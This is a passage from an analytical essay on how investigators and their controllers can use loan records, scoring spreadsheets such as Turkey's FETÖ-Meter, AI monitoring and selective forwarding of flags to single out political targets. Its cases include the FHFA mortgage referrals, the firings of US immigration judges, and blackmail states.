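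| Donald Trump | Two neighboring houses in Florida, from 1993 | Seven weeks | None |

Some of these people are better comparisons for Cook than others. Duffy and Zeldin took their second loans around the time work brought them to Washington, and an honest person who moves can easily hold two main-home mortgages. Chavez-DeRemer's case is much closer to Cook's. She refinanced her longtime home in Oregon and within two months bought a house near an Arizona golf course, promising to live there for at least a year. Her spokesperson said the couple had meant to retire there until she decided to run for Congress. Trump's loans resemble Cook's most closely in timing, and he rented out both houses, but the loans are far too old to prosecute. All three cabinet members denied wrongdoing. A White House spokesperson said they had followed the law, whereas Cook had committed fraud "blatantly and intentionally."

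That distinction might be correct, but it depends on intent, which an investigator can learn only by examining the borrower. Pulte is not known to have referred any of the cabinet members for examination. The comparison suggests that two main-home declarations were not enough, on their own, to get an official referred, though it does not clear Cook.

Research supports the idea that false declarations are common, though it covers borrowers in general rather than public officials. In *Owner‐occupancy fraud and mortgage performance*, Elul, Payne and Tilson (2023) found that about a third of borrowers who were in effect investors had claimed they would live in the house. The practice was not confined to the housing bubble of the 2000s, and it appeared both in loans held by banks and in loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

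The one-third figure covers only investors, who are a minority of borrowers, so it does not show how many borrowers lie overall. Nor does it apply to officials, many of whom need one home in their district and another near their work. Nobody has published the share of senior officials who have two main-home mortgages. ProPublica's findings give a rough minimum for one small group: three of about two dozen members of the president's cabinet, or one in eight. Either those three are as innocent as they claim, and a search for such mortgages has a high false-alarm rate, or the agency has left at least three offenders alone.

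### Pulte's defense

Pulte has repeatedly claimed that his investigations are nonpartisan, as Senate Democrats' *Letter to GAO re FHFA Mortgage Fraud Investigations* (2025) acknowledges. Some of the record supports his claim. *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks* (Martinez, 2026) reported that by early September the agency had barred 51 people from working with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that year, more than in any previous calendar year. *FHFA requests power to pursue fraud more directly* (Sinnock, 2026) reported that the agency has also asked Congress for wider powers to enforce the rules and refer cases. An agency that pursued fraud only as a cover for attacking Democrats would have little reason to do either.

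The suspensions, however, concern people who do business with the two companies, and an agency can be strict with them while being selective about its political targets. Pulte's later cuts to the office of his agency's inspector general, which employs dozens of agents who investigate mortgage fraud, are also hard to reconcile with a general crackdown.

The party labels of the four targets don't prove that they were chosen for political reasons, though critics sometimes imply that they do. If half of all officials with questionable loans were Democrats or Democratic appointees, four names drawn at random would all come from that group one time in 16. Chance is a less likely explanation for the inclusion of a senator Trump had publicly attacked, the state official who had sued his company, and a central banker whose seat he wanted to fill.

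*Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Pulte also looked at the mortgages of Todd Blanche, a Trump loyalist who was then second in command at the Justice Department and is now attorney general. The report relies on unnamed sources. Pulte's lawyer denied that he had examined Blanche's files, and spokespeople for both men's agencies called the story an attempt to divide them. If the report is true, it counts against the idea that Pulte searched only for Democrats, but the search would still be selective if it followed a personal quarrel. The two men were clashing at the time over the investigations of Trump's adversaries, and some officials believed that Pulte wanted material to pressure Blanche into moving faster. Blanche never faced a referral, and according to The Daily Beast, Pulte concluded that Blanche's records were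 in order.

### Where the names came from

Pulte could answer much of the criticism by explaining how each file reached him. He has mentioned a "tip" without elaborating, according to The Real Deal (2025). Acting on tips is normal, and an agency with few investigators can't read every loan. But whoever sends a tip has already chosen whom to examine. If Trump's supporters search his opponents' loans and send in what they find, an official who treats every tip alike will still refer mostly Trump's opponents. He would be careless about the base rate, even though he hadn't chosen anyone himself.

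But Fannie Mae employees alleged that senior officials had improperly directed staff to open the mortgage files of James and others. Fannie Mae's investigators tried to find out who gave the orders and whether Pulte had authority to seek the documents, and they passed the matter to the agency's acting inspector general. No public finding has settled whether the allegation is correct. If it is, someone chose a person first and then looked for an offense, as Brandt does with Keller.

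The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, may settle whether the search was selective. Eight Democratic senators asked in November 2025 for an inquiry into the four referrals, and the GAO agreed in December. RISMedia (2025) lists its planned topics, including the rules for starting fraud investigations and referring people for prosecution, the rules for disclosing private financial records, and any changes Pulte had made. The GAO planned to begin in April 2026, according to National Mortgage News' *GAO to investigate FHFA's Pulte over mortgage fraud claims*. Mother Jones described the inquiry as still under way when Pulte announced his cuts that fall. The most useful evidence would be an access log showing who opened each borrower's file, when, and for what stated reason. It would show whether the search began with a borrower's name, which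 would make it selective, or with a rule applied to every loan, which would mean the critics are wrong about at least that part.

### The Palantir partnership

The referrals are evidence about people using loan records, and they bear on AI only by analogy. On May 28, 2025, Fannie Mae (2025) announced a "Crime Detection Unit" that would use AI software from Palantir, which also supplied the Metropolitan Police pilot. No public evidence connects the software to the Schiff referral, which was made the same month. The software was to start with multifamily lending (loans on apartment buildings), according to Bisnow's *Fannie Mae Launches AI-Powered Mortgage Fraud Prevention*, while the referrals concern officials' own homes. Complaints inside Fannie Mae describe managers telling staff to open files.

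A tool of this kind could make it easier or harder to excuse the choice of whom to examine. An agency could use it to run 200 checks on one senator's loans at almost no cost. But the agency could also run one check on every senator's loans, so it could no longer claim to lack the staff to examine everyone. If Pulte's agency applied his rule to all members of Congress and the cabinet and published the totals without names, the public would learn the missing base rate, which is the share of these officials who match the rule. An inspector could then ask why only some matches led to referrals.

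### Factional ties in Chinese corruption cases

Four referrals are too few for statistical analysis. China's anti-corruption campaigns have produced enough cases for researchers to test whether investigators favor some factions, although these studies examined human investigators, not AI.

Zhu and Zhang (2017), in *Weapons of the Powerful*, examined changes of leadership in Chinese provinces. They proposed that a new leader may use corruption cases to remove a rival's supporters, especially where a predecessor still has influence. They measured this competition from the informal power of incumbents and their predecessors, and compared it with data on corruption investigations. Competition raised the number of investigations of senior officials by up to 20 percent, and anti-corruption propaganda followed a similar pattern. If a province would otherwise have had 100 investigations, the largest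 effect would bring it to 120, so rivalry would account for at most a sixth of the total. Because the result is an average, it can't identify which officials were investigated because of rivalry, and those officials could all have taken bribes.

In *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, Lorentzen and Lu (2018) studied the campaign that Xi Jinping began after he became party leader in 2012. They asked whether personal ties to members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, affected an official's chance of being investigated. They concluded that the campaign was mainly a sincere attempt to reduce corruption that was undermining promotion on merit. Ties to the other members of the committee gave no protection, but officials with ties to Xi himself appeared to be exempt.

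The two findings in that study can both be true, because a campaign can pursue real corruption across most of a government and still spare one circle. Someone who checked only the people it caught would find mostly guilty officials and might call it fair. Researchers can detect the exemption only if they also count the officials nobody investigated. Even then, finding few investigations in Xi's circle would not prove that he protected it, because he may have promoted unusually honest people. Separating protection from honesty would require an independent measure of corruption within the circle, which is hard to get when the investigators are the main source of such evidence.

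### Where officials switched off Zero Trust

Zero Trust, a program that cross-referenced Chinese civil servants' records, raises the same problem. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies, and that it looked for signs such as unusual property transfers, land deals and construction contracts. It ran in only about 30 counties and cities, roughly 1 percent of the country's area, so the more than 8,700 people it identified all came from those places. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment, so someone still decided what happened to each person it flagged.

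Several places then stopped using the program, including Mayang County, Huaihua City and Li County in Hunan province. A researcher on the project suggested to the newspaper that officials there might not feel comfortable with the technology. They may have feared what it would find about them, or they may have had practical objections, since the program was poor at explaining its results and people had to check its output before anyone could act on it. No public evidence shows that a leader switched it off to protect a particular person.

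Switching the program off is still a choice about whom to examine, and it may be easier to defend than ordering a search of one rival, because nobody has to name a favored official. The program no longer examines anyone in Mayang County, while a civil servant in a place that kept it can still lose a post over the kind of property transfer it used to look for in Mayang.

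## Choosing what counts as misconduct

Brandt could examine all twelve permit officials the same way and still single one out, because he also decides which facts count as signs of misconduct. If he knows the officials' records before he writes the rule, he can do this without making a false statement.

### Two officials and several rules

Suppose that two of the twelve have these records:

| | Official A | Official B |
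|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 70% | 30% |
| Average time to decide | 60 days | 140 days |
| Cases reversed on appeal | 4% | 9% |

If Brandt wants to remove A, he can flag officials with high grant rates and explain that someone who approves so much may be careless or taking bribes. If he wants to remove B, he can flag officials who are slow or who lose too many appeals. Each rule applies to everyone, has a respectable purpose and relies on true figures, but none describes an offense. The law doesn't forbid A to grant 70 percent of applications, so a high grant rate is at most a reason to check whether A takes bribes.

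Brandt also chooses the threshold. Suppose the twelve grant rates are 30, 38, 42, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55, 58, 62, 66 and 70 percent, an average of about 51. A limit of 60 percent flags three officials, but a limit of 68 percent flags only A. Brandt also chooses whether to flag high rates or rates far from the average. B's rate of 30 percent is 21 points below the average and A's rate of 70 percent is 19 points above it, so a rule based on distance from the average would flag B first, while a rule based on high rates would never flag B.

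Even the appeals figure depends on whether lost appeals are counted per application or per refusal. Suppose that only refused applicants can appeal. Out of every 100 applications, A refuses 30 and loses 4 appeals, which is 13.3 percent of the refusals. B refuses 70 and loses 9 appeals, or 12.9 percent, so A has the slightly worse record per refusal.

### The FETÖ-Meter

Combining many criteria into a score does not remove these choices, because somebody has to decide how many points each criterion earns. The best-documented example, a Turkish military spreadsheet that did not use AI, turned personal data about officers into a score that could end their careers.

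On July 15, 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces attempted a coup in which about 250 people died. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, and calls them the Fethullahist Terrorist Organization, or FETÖ. The military counted 8,651 soldiers who took part, about 1.5 percent of its personnel. The government believed many more secret followers still held their posts. Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who ran the navy's personnel department, designed the FETÖ-Meter in Excel to find them.

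Turkut and Yıldız (2021), in *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown*, give the fullest account of it, which the civil liberties group Statewatch published. Yaycı put the system's size at 97 main criteria and about 290 sub-criteria. Turkey's state news agency reported 70 and 249, and said that the system had started with only 29 main criteria. A scoring card that a pro-government journalist, Nedim Şener, published in 2018 has 58 main criteria. The differences may simply reflect successive versions. Yaycı confirmed that the card was authentic, and these are some of its entries:

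| What the officer or a relative had done | Points |
|---|---|
| Used or downloaded ByLock, a messaging app | 4.000 |
| Donated to an organization that the government later closed | 3.000 |
| Joined the coup attempt, or came under suspicion of it | 1.800–3.000 |
| Had a relative who lost a post by emergency decree | 0.050–2.500 |
| Studied at the Military Academy for general staff officers | 0.150–0.700 |
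| Received high evaluations from superiors | 0.200–0.600 |
| Served as a military attaché, at NATO or elsewhere abroad | 0.100–0.300 |
| Divorced in 2015 or 2016 | 0.150 |
| Married after a very short engagement or none | 0.050 |

Even a score below 1 point meant that an officer would be monitored. A score from 1 to just under 2 meant a thorough investigation, and from 2 to just under 3 it meant suspension or dismissal. At 3 points, dismissal was mandatory. Şener wrote that a score of zero was almost impossible and that even officers who achieved it had faced investigation.

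If an officer with no connection to Gülen graduated with high grades, won early promotion, received high evaluations, served as an aide to a senior commander, completed general staff training and held a NATO post, he would score 0.75 points at the bottom of each range on the card and 2.5 at the top. The lower score means only monitoring, while the higher one is enough for dismissal. The criterion about relatives also allowed one dismissal to lead to another. When an officer lost his post by decree, his brother's score could rise by up to 2.5 points, although the brother had done nothing new.

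The government had a reason for treating success as suspicious. Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018), a pro-government account, states that the movement cheated in exams, jailed rival officers through sham trials and promoted its own people into the vacancies. If so, early promotion is evidence of membership, but it may be weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of officers were members, and that 40 percent of members and 20 percent of other officers won early promotion. An early promotion would then raise the probability that an officer was a member from 5 to 9.5 percent, so more than nine in ten officers promoted early would have no link to the movement.

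Yaycı's unit opened in September 2016 on an order from the navy's commander, and Turkut and Yıldız found no law that authorized it. It collected records from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, including 19 million lines of banking data. It profiled at least 810,000 people, who according to Daily Sabah included retired officers and relatives. The newspaper says the system identified 4,500 suspects in the navy, but that figure counts people the system flagged, who were not necessarily proven members.

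According to both accounts, the unit's staff included officers whom prosecutors had earlier put on trial, in cases that Daily Sabah blames on the movement. The government could argue that these officers knew their enemy best, but they also had a strong motive for revenge. A former member of the unit told Turkut and Yıldız that the FETÖ-Meter was built on lists of names that such officers had already drawn up, and that some people on the lists were dead. Yaycı said he had begun work seven or eight years before the coup attempt. If the names came first, the criteria served to justify choices that people had already made.

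That former member was one of ten people the study's researchers interviewed between October 2020 and January 2021. All ten had served in the navy, lost their posts and gone to Europe as refugees or asylum seekers, and all denied any link to Gülen. The researchers found them through personal contacts and each other. Six had been arrested, and some described torture. Their accounts can show how the system treated particular people, but not how often it was wrong, because the researchers did not interview officers who had scored high and kept their posts. Some testimony is also secondhand. Two interviewees had heard that having a disabled child counted against an officer, though this is not among the published criteria.

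The strongest evidence is in the dismissal papers the interviewees shared. One officer's papers cited high grades from commanders who allegedly belonged to the movement, service on international missions and a "suspicious marriage process." Another officer said the navy had used his master's degree from Purdue University in the United States and his score of 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam against him. Babacan's *Software to identify Gülenists within the military*, a separate news report, described a program that gave officers negative points for extra foreign missions and suspiciously rapid promotion. The program labeled each officer green, yellow or red, and a yellow or red label led to further investigation.

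Published counts of military dismissals differ because they cover different dates and procedures. Turkey dismissed 13,682 members of the armed forces by emergency decree, a method it used until July 2018. Dismissals then continued by other means, and the total had reached 20,311 by about October 2020 and 21,650 by April 2021, when the defense minister said another 3,157 cases were under way.

Turkut and Yıldız attribute all 20,311 of the earlier dismissals to the FETÖ-Meter, but their evidence cannot establish this. In March 2019, Al-Monitor reported that the army was only then about to join the navy in using it, and the army had its own tracking system. The number of officers who lost their posts because of a score is unknown.

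The government's stated reason for the dismissals was membership in a terrorist organization. Some of those dismissed may really have been members, and dismissed for that reason. But when an officer was dismissed over a foreign degree and good grades, the evidence of membership was an ordinary successful career.

### AI searches for disloyalty

Yaycı's unit had to write hundreds of criteria and find records to match them. With a language model, an official could describe a criterion in a short phrase, such as "hostile to the president," and apply it to every message an agency holds. According to two American news reports in 2025, officials were doing or planning something similar.

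In Reuters' April article *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, two unnamed sources said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to monitor Microsoft Teams and other communication software. A third source said DOGE was looking for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language." Reuters could not confirm that such a system was in use. The EPA said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but it did not directly address whether it was monitoring its staff. One source recalled a manager warning people to be careful about what they typed, so the claim could have silenced employees even if no software was running.

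In July, The Washington Post reported that a group working for Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had asked the CIA, the National Security Agency and others for emails and chat logs, intending to search them with AI for employees working against the administration's agenda. The report relied on unnamed insiders and described the effort as unsuccessful so far, according to Marcus in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*. Gabbard's press secretary dismissed the report as "falsehoods from anonymous sources who lack credibility" in a statement that Newsmax published in full. The statement did not specifically address whether the group had requested the messages.

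ODNI's *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)* lists rooting out politicization of intelligence among the group's official tasks. That is a proper aim if it means finding analysts who slant their conclusions to help a party, but it becomes a loyalty test if "politicization" means disagreeing with the president. An AI system could search for either. Six House Democrats asked the acting inspector general whether anyone had faced discipline because of the group's work, according to Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Reps. Lofgren, Raskin, & Dem Colleagues Demand Answers* (2025). Gabbard closed the group in February 2026, according to AP's *Gabbard ends intelligence reform task force*. No public evidence shows that anyone lost a job because of either alleged search.

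Agencies have monitored and dismissed staff over their communications without such a search. President Obama created a program against "insider threats" in 2011 after a major leak, and agency heads could use it to punish conduct other than leaking, according to The Dissenter's *Elon Musk's DOGE Reportedly Installed AI To Root Out 'Disloyal' Government Employees*. In early 2025 Gabbard said she had fired more than 100 intelligence officers after employees used a classified network to discuss sexual themes and gender transition surgery. A conservative magazine had published the chats first, according to Government Executive (2025). A ban on personal conversation over a classified network would be reasonable. To tell whether Gabbard applied it evenly, an investigator would need to know how many other officers chat there about sports or their children, and whether those officers were disciplined.

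### The dismissed immigration judges

American immigration judges decide whether migrants may stay in the country, but they work for the Justice Department, and the attorney general can remove them. If the test for misconduct became public, one based on a judge's grant rate, the share of cases in which the judge lets the migrant stay, would be easier to defend than one based on loyalty, because it concerns how the judge does the job.

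The United States had about 700 immigration judges at the start of 2025. By December the Trump administration had fired about 100, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Are Getting Fired as Trump Pursues Immigration 'Purge'* (2025). Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* cites a Congressional Research Service figure of more than 200 by early 2026, which also includes resignations. No public evidence suggests that AI chose any of the judges who were fired.

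Whether the immigration judges fired by the Trump administration look lenient depends partly on what their grant rates are compared with. CNN's *Inside the Trump administration's unprecedented purge of immigration judges* (2025) found at least 30 fired judges who had granted 30 percent or more of their asylum claims. This is weak evidence of leniency, because that threshold is below the national average, which was 45 percent in fiscal 2024, counting other relief from deportation. Cottrell's *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court* (2025) provides stronger evidence from San Francisco, where eleven of the twelve fired judges had grant rates above 90 percent.

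San Francisco's court grants relief unusually often, however, so it is better to compare the fired judges with their colleagues there than with the national average. The court grants relief in 71 percent of cases, and five of the first seven judges fired there had higher rates, according to ABA Journal's *Trump administration fires immigration judges*. If half the court's judges were above its overall rate, a random choice of seven would include five or more of them about a fifth of the time. The later figures are much harder to attribute to chance. The court had about 21 judges. Even if 14 of them had granted relief in more than 90 percent of cases, a random choice of twelve would include eleven or more of those 14 less than 1 percent of the time.

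The administration could still have chosen which judges to fire on a basis other than grant rates. Michigan Public's *The DOJ has been firing judges with immigrant defense backgrounds* (2025) describes NPR's review of the backgrounds of 70 judges fired between February and October. About 44 percent had defended immigrants and had never worked for the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law. That was more than double the share who had worked only on the government's side. In New York, former defenders granted relief 77.8 percent of the time and former government prosecutors 60.6 percent, according to Documented. Firing judges for having defended immigrants would therefore remove many lenient judges, even if the administration never considered grant rates.

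Some firings fit neither explanation well. In February 2025 the department fired a class of twelve new judges before they had heard a case, so they had no grant rates. Many others were nearing the end of a two-year trial period, when judges are easier to remove, but twelve of the 70 had passed it. One of those who had passed it, Shira Levine, suspects she was fired for refusing the government's request to dismiss a case, which would have allowed officers to detain the migrant. The department also fired Christopher Day, a military lawyer serving as a temporary judge, after five weeks. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports a suspicion that he had granted asylum too often, but the reason remains unclear.

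The Justice Department told NPR that it does not target judges for their past work. It said it had fired fewer than 55, but gave no details, and that it evaluates every judge on conduct, impartiality, adherence to the law, productivity and professionalism. Yet several of the judges received only a standard email citing the president's constitutional powers. When the department alleges no misconduct, it is not using such a charge as a pretext, even if it is punishing a judge for honest rulings.

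### What official policy says about outliers

In August 2025, EOIR, the agency that runs the immigration courts, issued guidance that gives it a way to base a misconduct charge on judges' grant rates. *Adjudicator Independence and Impartiality* (2025) says it is inappropriate to judge impartiality by outcomes alone. But it adds that "adjudicatory outliers or statistically improbable outcome metrics" may indicate bias and warrant close examination, after controlling for sample size and the kinds of cases a judge hears.

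The guidance is statistically sensible because it treats an outlier as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of guilt. But it does not specify how far from the average a judge must be to count as an outlier or who does the calculation, and it leaves the attorney general free to remove judges anyway. EOIR had already introduced a competing standard in 2018 by setting individual goals for completing cases. Those goals measure speed, so a judge could miss them with an average grant rate or meet them with an unusually high one.

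The agency's current leaders accuse their predecessors of the same misuse. In *Judicial Conduct and Professionalism* (2026), EOIR director Daren Margolin wrote that the agency's leaders from 2021 to 2024 appeared to have used misconduct complaints as a pretext to remove judges over personal or policy disagreements. He cited "credible allegations" but gave no details. In 2022, the Biden administration had angered Republicans by declining to keep a handful of judges after their trial periods. The department reinstated two of those judges in 2025.

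Margolin also reported that before about 2018, appellate immigration judges could file misconduct complaints against the judges below them, who had no workable way to file one in return. Once the agency applied the same process in both directions, complaints by appellate judges fell from 43 in fiscal 2017 to 3 in fiscal 2018. This supports his view that many of the earlier complaints came from policy disagreements. It could also mean that appellate judges stopped making justified complaints because they feared retaliation.

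### When an unusual pattern is evidence of abuse

An investigator has to rule out chance before treating an outlier as suspicious. Suppose a judge hears ordinary cases and would grant 45 percent of them in the long run. By chance, that judge will grant 60 percent or more about 13 percent of the time over 20 cases, but almost never over 500.

Differences in caseload can also be an innocent explanation, as Keller's late-night stalls showed, but they can't always account for the gap. In New York, where chance largely decides which judge hears a case, Documented found that one judge granted relief in 96.5 percent of cases and another in 3.9 percent. If their cases were alike, the two would have disagreed on more than nine in ten. Access to a lawyer doesn't explain all such gaps either. David Kim, whom the administration fired in September 2025, granted relief in 91.6 percent of cases, and 98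 percent of the migrants before him had lawyers. His colleague Sha Sha Xu granted relief in 29 percent of cases, although migrants had lawyers in 95 percent of Xu's cases.

Gaps that large suggest that judges are applying different standards, but they don't show which standard is right or that any judge is corrupt. Asylum judges must decide whether they believe a frightened witness, and honest people can disagree about that. A fair rule would require investigating judges with very low denial rates as well as those with very high ones. Under the first Trump administration, the Justice Department instead promoted judges with very high denial rates, including one whose rate was 98 percent when the national rate was about 57 percent, according to Roll Call.

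Different kinds of abuse should leave different patterns within an official's own decisions. An official who takes bribes from a consultant should favor that consultant's clients, while an honestly lenient official is lenient to everyone with a similar claim. An investigator could therefore check whether A's approvals cluster around certain applicants, and whether B's delays fall mainly on one group. If A treats similar applications alike, a 70 percent grant rate suggests a generous view of the rules and is only weak evidence of misconduct. The investigator would still have to read the files, because an official could be consistently wrong about the law.

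Comparing officials with the average has another weakness when the controller also hires and fires them, because each replacement can shift the average. Suppose five judges grant 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80 percent of claims, and a rule flags anyone at least 20 points above the average. The average is 44, so the rule flags only the judge at 80. The controller replaces that judge with one who grants 5 percent. The average falls to 29, and the rule now flags the judge at 50. After another such replacement, the average is 20, and the rule flags the judge at 40, who was below the original average and still grants the same share of claims.

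Something similar may be happening in the real immigration courts, although changes in law, policy and caseload have also affected the average grant rate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), new judges have been advised to grant asylum more sparingly, and two-thirds of them list no experience in immigration law. Wallace (2026) contends in *Immigration Courts Were Never Independent. Why The President Is Testing The Limits* that many of the judges who stayed have given in to pressure. Judges denied 50 percent of asylum claims in June 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump*. In June 2026 they granted 5.5 percent, according to TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that analyzes court data. A judge who grants 30 percent of claims would have been stricter than average in 2024 but now stands out as lenient.

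## Holding back, passing on and leaking reports

An office AI can apply the same fair rule to every official and still help with a purge, because its controller may decide which reports leave the office. The controller can pass on reports about disfavored officials and hold back those about allies without falsifying any record. This selective forwarding misleads the recipient about how the two groups compare. It also leaves the controller with unused reports that he can leak or use as threats.

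### Two groups with ten flags each

Suppose a city has 200 officials, half appointed by the previous mayor and half by the present one. An office AI examines all of them in the same way and flags ten officials in each group. The mayor's chief of staff, who controls the reporting channel, forwards all ten flags on the earlier appointees to the city's inspector general, but only one on the present mayor's appointees. If the inspector general believes the set is complete, she will infer misconduct rates of 10 percent and 1 percent, although the AI flagged both groups at the same rate.

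Careful statistics do not protect her from being misled, because the chief of staff removed the other nine flags before she saw any numbers, and the eleven reports she has contain no trace of them. If officials in both groups were equally likely to be flagged, eleven flags would split at least ten to one against the earlier appointees less than 1 percent of the time. She can therefore rule out chance with some confidence, and will probably conclude that the earlier appointees behave worse.

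Checking the reports for accuracy would not help either. Suppose investigators can confirm half of the AI's flags in each group. The inspector general would confirm about five of the ten she received on the earlier appointees, just as she would if the chief of staff had held nothing back. He can also choose which ally to report. If he picks the one with the weakest flag, she will probably clear that official, leaving the mayor's appointees with no confirmed misconduct.

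Leaving out the comparison can hurt each accused official. Suppose all 20 flags concern officials who approved building repairs without visiting the site. Seen alone, the ten flags on earlier appointees look like the bad habits of an old administration. All 20 might show that the city had too few cars for site visits, which gave officials in both groups the same excuse. In that case, the nine withheld flags are evidence in favor of the ten accused. The chief of staff can do similar damage within one report by deleting a note that a manager had suspended site visits that month.

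He can reasonably argue that somebody has to screen the flags, because forwarding every one would overwhelm the inspector general with false alarms and put many honest officials under suspicion. But an honest screener would apply the same standard to both groups. To check whether he did, she would need to see the nine flags he held back and his reasons.

### Why silence costs the controller so little

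In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a listener can have reason to treat an informed party's silence as the worst possible news. Their result requires that the listener know the party has the information. It also requires that others can verify anything the party discloses, so the party can stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose the chief of staff has a count of the flags on the mayor's appointees, and the inspector general knows he has it. The count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, and he wants her to think it is low. If he says nothing, she might first guess the average of 5. But he would gain by showing a count of 4 or less, so she should infer from his silence that the count is between 5 and 10, with an average of 7.5. He would then gain by showing a 5, 6 or 7 too, which leaves 8 to 10, with an average of 9. Repeating the argument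 eliminates 8 and then 9. She should therefore treat his silence as an admission of ten flags, so he gains nothing by hiding them.

Dye (1986) observed in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that most theories of disclosure reached a similar conclusion. Yet company managers often keep quiet. One explanation, from Dye (1985) in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that investors may not know whether the managers have any information to disclose. A manager who knows nothing cannot easily prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

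In the city, the chief of staff may have no count because nobody ran the AI on the mayor's appointees. Let q be the probability of that. If he has no count, her best guess remains 5. If he has one, he stays silent only when it is at or above some threshold t. Her estimate after silence is the average over both possibilities:

Estimate = [5q + (1 − q)(t + … + 10)/11] / [q + (1 − q)(11 − t)/11]

The threshold t settles at the lowest count he would rather hide than show. When q is 50 percent, t is 6 and the estimate is about 5.9.

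| Probability that no count exists | Flags she should infer from silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 5.9 |
| 90% | 5.1 |

A chief of staff who is hiding ten flags therefore loses little if the inspector general seriously doubts that a count exists. A reporting channel whose total output is secret creates this doubt. The inspector general may not know whether the AI examined the mayor's appointees, whether it flagged any of them, or whether a person dismissed those flags as errors. In the first example she is even worse off, because she thinks the set is complete and does not suspect that anything was withheld.

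These models concern companies and investors and fit a city office imperfectly. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that the standard versions involve a single piece of private information, whereas a real company receives many over time. A controller with 20 flags can forward 11 and look cooperative, which may draw attention away from the other nine. The theory also depends on the sender caring what the listener believes, and a mayor who can cut the inspector general's budget may not care whether the inspector general is suspicious.

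### Unused reports as threats

Withholding a flag also gives the chief of staff power over the official it names, because he can threaten to forward it. Once he forwards it, he has little left to threaten with. He could use the nine flags he held back to keep nine of the mayor's own appointees obedient.

The political scientist Keith Darden has described a system of government in Ukraine that works this way without AI. In this system, leaders tolerate corruption, their agencies keep records of it, and the leaders use those records against people who disobey. In a secret recording from 1999, President Leonid Kuchma told his security chief how to win over the heads of collective farms before an election. A tax official should visit each one and say, "you understand clearly how much material we have on you." *Kompromat* (Choy, 2020) quotes this passage from Darden's early work on the subject.

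Darden's *The Integrity of Corrupt States* (2008) draws on a detailed study of Ukraine and an analysis of 132 countries to argue that bribery and embezzlement can strengthen a government. Where leaders permit and track graft, officials profit as long as they obey and risk prosecution if they stop. Such a state may be good at collecting taxes and suppressing opposition. Riabchuk (2018), in *Peculiar strength of a «weak state»*, similarly describes a "blackmail state" that rules through corruption, compromising files and selective use of the law. Riabchuk thinks this kind of state arose because institutions built for the Soviet Union could not function without the Communist Party directing them.

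The recordings are striking but limited evidence. According to Human Rights Watch, the opposition politician Oleksandr Moroz revealed their existence in November 2000. Darden himself says some were "supposedly" recorded on a given date. A taped order also doesn't show how many farm heads received the threat or gave in to it.

Ukrainian judges faced similar pressure. Appeals court judge Yuriy Vasilenko estimated that only 10 of about 200 judges in Kyiv were truly independent, according to the press report *Scare Tactics On the Rise In Ukraine*. He said that as soon as a judge took an independent stand, somebody would file a complaint. In a later case, Supreme Court chairman Onopenko chose not to seek another term in 2011, and a loyalist of President Yanukovych replaced him. Ukrainian experts claimed that Onopenko stepped aside in return for the government dropping criminal charges against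 his daughter, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine*. The claim is unproven, but if it is true, the government removed a senior judge without accusing him of anything, and a count of dismissals would not include him.

Choy, an economist, argues that even a ruthless government that could threaten anyone has reason to use evidence, because punishment works better when the public supports it, and people want to see real offenders punished. In his model, the most a government can demand for its silence is the harm that exposure would cause, which depends on how strongly the public wants offenders punished and how widely the government can spread the evidence. By this logic, a true flag is worth more to a blackmailer than a false one.

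In the model, a blackmailer may also not want misconduct to stop. Suppose an official gains 10 from taking bribes and would lose 30 if exposed. If the government has a 20 percent chance of catching him and demanding 30 for its silence, his expected loss is 6, so he keeps taking bribes. If the chance rises to 50 percent, his expected loss is 15 and he should stop. But the government can lower its demand to 20 or less, which makes the bribes worth taking again and keeps him under its control. This works only if he trusts the government not to raise its demand after catching him. Choy suggests that a government could earn this trust by building a reputation for restraint.

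Unused files are weaker evidence of blackmail than they may seem. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a prime minister of Pakistan, had a "dossier cell" that recorded offenses by members of the elite. A later government found no sign that anyone had acted on many of these reports, and Choy concludes that Bhutto was presumably keeping them for blackmail. Darden relays a similar observation about Soviet Lithuania, where the KGB's archives were full of reports of illegal activity that the authorities never pursued. But investigators everywhere drop cases because the evidence is weak or the offense is small. A threat, or an unused file that someone acts on just after an official disobeys, is much better evidence of blackmail.

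### Name checks at the FBI

American presidents of both parties obtained derogatory files on opponents and critics from the FBI, an agency meant to investigate crime. The main account is the Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, part of a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies that reported in 1976. Many requests were for a "name check," a search of the FBI's existing files for everything about a person, with no further investigation of whether old allegations were true. One former FBI official testified that the bureau gave the White House "every piece of information in our files." When a human relations council in Tennessee accused the FBI of racial discrimination in 1960, the bureau checked the council's board members and sent the attorney general allegations dating back to the late 1930s.

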